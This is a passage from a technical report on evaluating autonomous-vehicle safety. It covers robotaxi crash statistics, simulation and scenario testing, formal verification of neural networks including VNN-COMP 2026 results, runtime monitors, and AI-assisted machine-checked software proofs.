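Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths on average and a fleet that was 20% safer about 2.4, and no count of deaths could reliably tell these apart. The distance needed is approximately

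n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's rate. The constant z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a 20% improvement this comes to 11 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would average 124 deaths and the fleet 99, a gap about two and a half times the random variation in the fleet's count. Because the gap is squared, a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

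| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show that the fleet is no worse | Miles to show that it is 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Bishop (2016) argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, that testers should count crashes rather than deaths. A hundred cars could drive the necessary million miles or so in a year, and seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. This is sensible as long as the proportion of crashes that kill stays roughly the same. A car that almost never had minor collisions but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at speed would have a low crash rate but a high death rate.

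### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on police records and official estimates of distance driven. Waymo excludes freeways from the human figure and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For its own cars, Waymo counts every relevant crash in which the car made contact, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space.

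| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

Some of these counts are approximate because they were calculated from Waymo's rounded rates and percentages. The ranges allow for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for uncertainty in the figure for human drivers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

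Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The newer data show the same reduction. The reduction is smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes.

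The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Because the figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes, chance alone would allow anything from about 59% to 75%. The accompanying paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often. That probably explains much of the weaker result for rear-end crashes.

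Together, the studies establish that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on city streets in the same places. The difference would disappear only if Waymo had overestimated the human rate more than fivefold. The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, but even the pessimistic end of its range is a large improvement. For some narrower categories, such as airbag crashes between oncoming vehicles (9 against an expected 13), the data do not yet show a significant difference.

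Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it includes them in its serious-injury figures but does not report them separately. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a count that ignores fault includes the death. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. Its benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers all American roads, including rural highways that robotaxis do not use, so it is not quite the right comparison.

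### Disputes about the human benchmark

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year (The Verge Today, *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, 2026). Waymo replies that the precision of a comparison depends mainly on how many events the smaller group has had and how large the difference is. Waymo is correct, and the objection fails for injuries. The objection has some force for deaths, but the problem is that few deaths would be expected over the miles Waymo has driven, not that those miles are a small share of the national total.

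Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Waymo also counts injuries to people outside its cars.

The average human driver may also be too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, whereas Regulation 185 refers to a "competent and careful" driver. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. A related objection is that many human drivers have old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that partly addresses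 this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against recent models that had modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, although many drivers of new cars are still careless.

Police never hear about some human crashes. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for reported injuries by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the reduction would still be large, at about 74%, but the estimated difference in injury crashes would be only about 510. This undermines Waymo's claim in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, because 841 is the estimated difference in injury crashes with the correction.

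The choice of outcome and benchmark can greatly change the result, as in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA suggested that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable might explain the low figure. Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood probably adds to the gap, because it produces a crash rate for human drivers of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, against 2.49 in Los Angeles. Some weighting is necessary, since a robotaxi working mostly in a crowded city centre faces more danger than the average car in the county. But Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

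### How far outsiders can repeat the work

Waymo lets anyone download its mileage by city, a list of the crashes it counted with their federal report numbers, and the comparisons. Another file divides miles and human crashes into small map squares, so researchers can repeat the neighbourhood weighting. But in the edition that ran to March 2026, Waymo labelled that file as ending in March 2025. If that label is right, outsiders can't reproduce the latest weighting exactly. They also have to trust the mileage, since the company measures it, though the crash counts come from reports that federal rules require.

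Researchers can also make the mistake of comparing crash rates that use different units. When two human-driven cars collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the second number. Comparing it with the first would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

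Before IIHS could compare crash rates, its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports, along with cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They then read the accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them. Teoh and colleagues call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. The human drivers in the comparison had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. In Austin, Waymo appeared 4% worse than human drivers, but the magazine puts its mileage there at only 555,000. Human drivers at the four-city average would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one fewer Waymo crash would have reversed the result.

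Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for other companies. They can still compare a fleet's mix of crash types with that of human drivers, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal reports. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human crashes, the fleet is relatively good at intersections. But a fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers in every situation would have the same mix as they do, so the comparison cannot show whether a fleet is safer overall.

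### After a software update or a move to a new city

All these calculations treat the fleet as an unchanging system, but developers change the software as testing exposes its faults. In *Driving to safety*, the journal version of their report, Kalra and Paddock add that these changes may require still more miles, because the technology will have changed by the end of a long test.

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software. The company says that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers have long pooled several manufacturers' systems when studying automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect on crashes, but it is a poor way to check the latest release. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the pooled rate would rise by less than 4% after 10 million miles.

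Waymo's fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, under four weeks of driving without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show that a new software version had a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. Driving the 275 million miles needed to show the same for deaths would take about 70 weeks, and the company would probably have updated the software again by then.

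Evidence gathered before a software update can still apply if the update has not changed how the car behaves in the situations that were tested. Engineers can check this by running recorded drives through both versions and comparing their decisions. Where the decisions match, the old miles still provide some evidence, and testers can concentrate on the situations where they differ. Reusing old evidence is easier to justify after a small change to written rules than after retraining a neural network, because retraining can alter behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change.

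Estimating the taxi's crash rate in a new city requires a different assumption. The taxi's crash probability c(s) in each kind of situation s, such as turning across a cycle lane in the rain, must stay the same, with only the frequency of each situation changing. If c(s) is known, the new city's crash rate is the sum of p(s) × c(s) over all situations, where p(s) is how often situation s occurs there. A city with twice as many cyclists then needs no new test of how the taxi drives around cyclists. The assumption fails if local cyclists behave differently or if the city contains situations that the old one did not.

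Waymo's published comparison includes no city with much snow, but in July 2026 the company was preparing driverless service in Denver. It was also testing its software on a new Hyundai vehicle. The earlier results are some evidence about both, but calculating how much requires assumptions about snow and the new hardware. Local evidence takes time to collect. According to its September 2025 release notes, Waymo left Atlanta out of the comparison because it had driven too few miles there (Waymo, 2025).

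Insurers often take a weighted average of old and new experience, Z × new + (1 − Z) × old, and increase Z as local data accumulate. This is sensible for setting a premium because the insurer can correct it the next year. But a regulator has to decide whether to allow the service when Z is close to zero because nearly all the evidence comes from elsewhere.

### Testing by scenario

A taxi could drive for months before meeting an unlit cyclist in the rain, but a test team can stage the encounter in an afternoon. In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a situation with adjustable values, such as the speeds of the cyclist and the taxi, the rainfall and the moment when the cyclist comes into view. Each set of values gives one test. Engineers take the situations from crash records, recordings of ordinary traffic and analysis of what could go wrong. They need to draw the values together, because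 cyclists ride more slowly in heavy rain, and drawing speed and rainfall separately would produce many cases that hardly ever occur.

An outside team has tried this on a complete driving system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The software demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving competencies they examined. It crashed 0.00301 times per mile, or once every 332 miles, which they put at about 1,000 times the average human rate. They also found dangerous situations that nobody had known this software handled badly. Counting crashes on the road would soon have exposed a system this bad. The method would be most useful for telling a good system from a very good one, which this trial does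 not test.

No team can test every combination of conditions. A single situation with ten adjustable values, each with ten settings, would need 10 billion tests. A claim to have covered 95% of scenarios means little without the list of scenarios, because the percentage is calculated only from situations that somebody thought to include.

Testers can roughly estimate how often a vehicle will meet a situation missing from the list. Suppose they sort 100,000 encounters recorded on the road into types, and 50 types appear exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about 50 in 100,000, or one in 2,000, by a standard statistical method called Good–Turing estimation. A taxi with hundreds of encounters a day would meet something new every week or so. The estimate does not show how dangerous the new situations will be.

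### Oversampling rare dangers

If a simulator generated traffic exactly as it occurs, nearly all its computing time would go on uneventful driving. Importance sampling is a way to simulate dangerous cases far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Let f(x) be 1 if the car crashes in scenario x and 0 if it does not. After n simulated scenarios drawn from q, the estimated crash probability is

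P = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Multiplying by p/q reduces the weight of each crash by as much as the simulator exaggerated its frequency. The estimate is right on average if the simulator has some chance of producing every scenario in which a real crash could happen.

Suppose a cyclist emerges from behind a parked van in one of every 100,000 turns that the taxi makes (an invented figure). The testers put such a cyclist into half of 10,000 simulated turns, and the taxi hits the cyclist 100 times. Each crash is weighted by the cyclist's real frequency divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00002 / 10,000, or one crash in 5 million turns. If the cyclist had appeared only as often as in real traffic, the testers would have needed 5 million simulated turns on average to see one crash.

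This result depends on the taxi not crashing in any of the other 5,000 turns, in which nothing unusual happened. A single crash in those turns would have had a weight of about 2 and raised the estimate to about one in 5,000. Five thousand turns without a crash are far too few to rule out a crash rate of one in a million in ordinary traffic. Importance sampling saves effort only if the testers already know which situations are dangerous. They also need to know p(x). If cyclists emerged from behind vans ten times as often as assumed, the true risk would be ten times the estimate.

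### Checking a simulator against real driving

Before relying on simulated crashes, an assessor needs evidence that the simulator matches reality. The usual check is to run the same scenario, such as a car approaching a cyclist, on a test track and in the simulator, and to compare when the car detected the cyclist, when it began to brake and where it stopped. Comparing only whether the car crashed would miss many errors, since a simulated car might detect the cyclist too early, brake too weakly and still stop in time. Engineers should make the comparison with track runs that they did not use to adjust the simulator. Agreement on a dry track at 20 miles per hour is little reason to trust the simulator in rain at 40, and nobody can safely stage the worst crashes to check the simulator against them.

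Road data can also test the simulator. If the simulator predicts one hard-braking event per 1,000 miles and the fleet has five, something is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. Hard braking is common enough to compare within days, but the simulator could predict it correctly and still be wrong about severe crashes.

Simulated road users are a frequent source of error. If the simulated drivers behind a self-driving taxi always keep a safe distance, the simulation will not show that braking suddenly can cause a rear-end collision. Replaying recorded traffic uses real behaviour, but the recorded road users cannot react to the taxi. If new software brakes earlier than the old version did, a recorded cyclist may ride straight into the taxi when a real cyclist would have steered around it. Models trained on real traffic do react, but their training data contains few examples of how people behave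 in the last second before a crash.

Waymo has used simulation to study deaths, on which road mileage provides the least evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the system would not repeat common human mistakes. But all the crashes in the sample came from human driving, so the exercise could not reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make.

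Sensors are the hardest part to simulate. Water on a lens, a low sun or a reflection in a wet road can affect a camera in ways that a simulator reproduces badly, and a neural network may respond to small differences in an image that a person would never notice. Many simulations avoid the problem by giving the planning software a ready-made list of nearby objects. That tests whether the taxi gives way to a cyclist it knows about, but not whether it would have detected the cyclist. An end-to-end system may not use such a list, in which case the simulator has to generate camera images. Assessors can check these images by comparing the network's responses to real and simulated versions of the same scene, but only if someone has already recorded the real one.

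## What mathematical proof can establish about a neural network

Road tests and simulations try a neural network on a finite number of inputs. A network that handles all of them may still fail on an image that differs only slightly from one of them. Formal verification can rule out some of these failures by proving mathematically that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof uses the network's weights, so an outside examiner needs a copy of the network but does not have to rely on the maker's choice of test cases.

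### Local robustness

Researchers most often try to prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if its output keeps a stated property for every input within a distance ε of x. For an image classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same. The usual measure of distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, so every pixel may become up to ε brighter or darker independently of the others.

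A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. A single proof can cover all of these images, which are too many for any test programme to try.

A verification tool can prove that a network has a given property, find a counterexample (an input for which the property fails), or run out of time, which is not evidence either way.

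### A network with two units

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two such units and one input x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose a certifier wants proof that y is at most 1.5. The claim is true, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The quickest way to look for a proof is to work out the range of each unit separately. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

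Splitting the problem into two cases solves it:

- If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is below 0, the first unit is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

In a larger network, each unit whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. With n such units there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a network of ReLU units meets a given set of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. One such set is "every input value is between 0 and 1 and the first output is at least 3". Anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running it through the network, but no known algorithm quickly finds an input that meets the constraints in every case.

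The proof that verifying ReLU networks is hard translates a standard hard problem in logic into a network. The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "A or B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every such problem quickly. The result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

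### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, dedicated tools could verify only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues at Stanford University wanted to verify prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks could replace the table using less than three megabytes.

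Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a fault at an untested point between them.

The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables, allows their values to temporarily violate the ReLU function, and then corrects them. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. Often, only about 10% of the units had to be split.

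Katz and colleagues proved, for 42 of the networks, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. For 41 networks, they proved another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This took about four and a half days of computing, and they ran out of time on the other four networks. They also found an input for which one network's output contradicted the original table. There had already been signs of this fault in simulations, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

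One failure turned out to be a mistake in the property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the researchers report that this behaviour was acceptable. A certifier who receives a counterexample must likewise judge whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

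### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The best current tools replace each unit's separate range with straight lines that depend on the input. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units of the small network gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, and the claim follows without any split. Unlike separate ranges, the lines preserve the information that both units depend on the same x. Passing such bounds through a network layer by layer is called linear bound propagation.

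In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLU curves add up, and the final bound may again be too loose. The tool then splits one unit, or the range of one input, into two cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. It drops any case in which the bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the rest. This procedure is called branch and bound, and graphics processors can work on many cases at once. Most tools first search for a counterexample, since finding one disproves the property.

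### Results of the 2026 competition

Researchers compare verification tools every year at VNN-COMP, an international competition where the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It solved all 1,080 of the problems involving tiny sentence classifiers and 91% of the rest.

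"Solved" includes counterexamples, which made up 1,182 of the winner's answers. The table gives its results on seven of the 24 sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Time per problem | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 |
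| Indoor object classifiers, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 3.5 minutes on average | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Progress since 2017 has been large. Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem, with under two minutes allowed for each. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months by having an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems in the main track. Totals from different years are not directly comparable, because the problems change. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 main sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*,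 2025).

The traffic sign results are the most relevant to driving and the worst. No tool proved that any of these classifiers would keep its label under the permitted pixel changes, and the winning tool found changes that disproved 36 of the 45 claims. The sample is small, with three photographs for each of three networks, and the networks have an unusual design that restricts most weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power.

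Some properties involve more than an unchanged label. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. One property requires the estimate to move consistently in one direction as certain readings worsen or improve. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in this set. Such a proof could be part of the evidence that aviation certifiers now seek for learned components.

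Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or a counterexample that did not hold up, including the winner, which did so once. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one, but the organisers usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The problem setters had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. These proofs may be right, but a certifier should want a second tool to confirm them.

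The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, an outside examiner has to trust a single tool or run several. Retraining the network invalidates an old proof, but the tools can attempt a new one in minutes or hours, whereas a fleet would have to drive for months to gather fresh evidence about deaths.

### Larger networks

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 claims about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but 62% of the claims about transformers with roughly 70,000 parameters. Some of the VGG-16 claims allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves little uncertainty about the values of most units. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

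Even the test problems closer to driving are much simpler than the real task. One set uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a network that finds objects in images, and the winner proved 66 of its 72 claims. The images in this set measure 52 by 52 pixels, so a distant cyclist might occupy only one or two pixels. A driverless taxi's cameras produce far larger images, and the taxi must combine several of them over time.

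Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary classifiers label well over 95% of images correctly. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the full brightness range. It labelled 85% of images correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 60% would keep their correct label under such changes. For a similar classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 58% and 35%. A classifier that mislabels 42% of ordinary images is too inaccurate to use in a taxi, even with proofs about some of the others.

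### No formula for a pedestrian

A certifier would like proof that an autonomous taxi detects every pedestrian. This claim cannot be stated mathematically because nobody has defined the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian, including pedestrians who are in wheelchairs, in costumes, half hidden by a van or reflected in a shop window.

ACAS Xu's inputs are already physical quantities, so a condition such as "the other aircraft is directly ahead and close" translates into ranges of distance and angle. Such a condition is harder to express for a camera network, because its inputs are brightness values that mean nothing individually.

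Local robustness does not need the missing definition because it starts from an image that a person has labelled. The resulting proof covers only that image and its close neighbours, not other images of pedestrians. A network can also be robust but wrong. If the taxi's network classifies an image of a cyclist as a reflection, and does the same for every image within ε, it is robust at that point. For this reason, the competition's image problems generally start from images that the network classifies correctly.

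### Small changes and real variety

The image changes that verification tools can handle are often too small to matter on a road. The 3³⁰⁷² images in the earlier example would all look the same to a person. None of them shows the cyclist from another angle or in rain, and moving the cyclist two pixels to the left would usually produce an image far outside the set.

A proof may cover very little camera movement. In the problems for the indoor classifiers in the table, the camera shifts by about ten micrometres or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A taxi at 30 miles per hour travels ten micrometres in less than a millionth of a second. If each proof covers ten micrometres in either direction, it would take 50,000 proofs to show that the label for one object in one scene stays the same over one metre.

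A more promising approach is to vary the contents of the scene. In another set of problems, a generative network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The tool checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance as that distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings vary. The winner solved 20 of these 21 problems, finding 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Each proof covers changes that are meaningful to a driver, but only as the generative network draws them, so it doesn't cover spray from a lorry if the network never draws any.

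### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. Two processors that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore give slightly different outputs, and an input very close to the boundary between two labels may get a different label on each.

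Rounding also affects the verification tool. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 main steps and corrected it if it was too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

The 2026 competition checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the result to overturn another tool's proof. Using one version makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't show what the network would do on a car's own processor. Some tools can account for rounding in their bounds, and engineers can also prove a property with a safety margin. Rounding is probably the easiest of these limits to deal with if the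 certifier knows which hardware and software the car uses.

### From the network to the vehicle

A proof about a neural network does not cover the rest of the system. Even if the taxi's detector were proven to report the cyclist in every image in a given set, the planning software could discard the report, the brakes could fail, or a dirty lens could produce an image outside that set. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice ACAS Xu gives, but left for later work whether aircraft that follow that advice avoid each other.

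A proof that a neural network controls a system safely has to include the system's physics. One set of competition problems combines a controller with a description of how the controlled system moves, and requires safety in every state within given limits, not just near a few samples. The systems have two to six state variables, and the leading tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. Another set concerns a small drone, for which researchers trained a second network to approximate the laws of motion. The winner solved all 80 problems, but its proofs apply to the approximation, not directly to the drone.

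### A simple controller around the network

Engineers can add a safeguard that is simple enough to prove correct, without proving anything about the network itself. One such safeguard is a runtime monitor, a program that checks each of the network's decisions against a fixed rule. If a decision breaks the rule, a fallback controller takes over and performs a simple action, such as braking.

For the taxi, suppose that v is the highest speed it can reach before the next check, τ is the time until the fallback can begin to brake, and a is the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. The monitor lets the network drive only while the clear distance ahead is at least

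vτ + v²/(2a)

The taxi uses at most vτ of the required distance before the fallback starts to brake, where v is its speed and τ is the delay. This leaves the v²/(2a) it needs to stop at deceleration a. An engineer can repeat this argument at each check to prove that the taxi never hits a stationary obstacle, however badly the network behaves. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the required distance is 12 metres.

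The proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the taxi could hit the obstacle at more than 6 metres per second, or about 14 miles per hour. The rule also assumes that the obstacle doesn't move, so it does not cover a cyclist who rides out from behind a van. If the rule allowed for every possible movement, the taxi would have to drive very slowly through any busy street.

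The monitor also needs a measurement of the clear distance. If this comes from the same network that failed to detect the cyclist, the monitor will miss the cyclist too. A laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest solid object without classifying it, which removes the need to define a pedestrian, but it might register spray or steam as an obstacle and cause sudden stops in traffic. Stopping is also unsafe for a taxi on a level crossing and impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft in flight.

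A monitor may itself be a small network. The sentence classifiers in the competition could screen messages before they reach a larger language model, for example by recognising when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. A tool can analyse such a filter completely. For each problem, researchers rewrote a sentence in several ways, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around them. The filter misclassified at least one point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of those points may not correspond to any real sentence, so the filter could be better in practice.

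### Probabilistic guarantees

Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, can handle larger networks by giving a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that only needs to run the network on samples. Suppose a tester makes 999 random changes to an image of a cyclist and records how far each one lowers the network's score for "cyclist". If another change comes from the same random source, the chance that it lowers the score more than all 999 did is at most one in 1,000. If "cyclist" was still the top label even after the largest drop, it has at least a 99.9% chance of remaining the top label after the next random change.

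This method works for a network of any size and needs no knowledge of its structure. Like the estimates from simulated traffic, it depends on the samples resembling what the system will encounter in use. It does not protect against someone who searches for the one change that makes the network fail. An error rate of one in 1,000 is also too high for a camera that takes dozens of images a second, unless the rest of the system can tolerate an occasional error.

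### Machine-checked proofs of ordinary software

Much of the code in an autonomous system is not learned, including the code that decodes images, passes messages and writes logs. A fault in this code can crash the whole system. Engineers have long been able to prove such code correct, but doing so takes a great deal of work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

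Proofs about software are quickly becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that checks whether small test programs crash when given large numbers of generated inputs. The researchers turned these tests into mathematical statements about every possible input up to a certain size, and Claude wrote the proofs.

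The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) run to about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them all, because a proof checker can check them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a checker is a small program that rejects any invalid step, so it does not matter whether the AI sometimes writes nonsense. A third-party certifier can run the checker without trusting either the maker or the AI. Tools for verifying neural networks do not yet generally allow this.

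The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that during the work Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs for the "123 verified libraries" cover only 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never call. They also do not rule out wrong answers, so an image decoder that swapped left and right would pass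 as long as it did not crash. The project proved nothing about how a neural network behaves.

Proving that software gives the right answer requires a precise statement of what "right" means, and people often get that statement wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of programming problems with formal specifications, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries, all of which its creators had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026), writing for a company that sells verification, argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Keles (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026) is optimistic about the method but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

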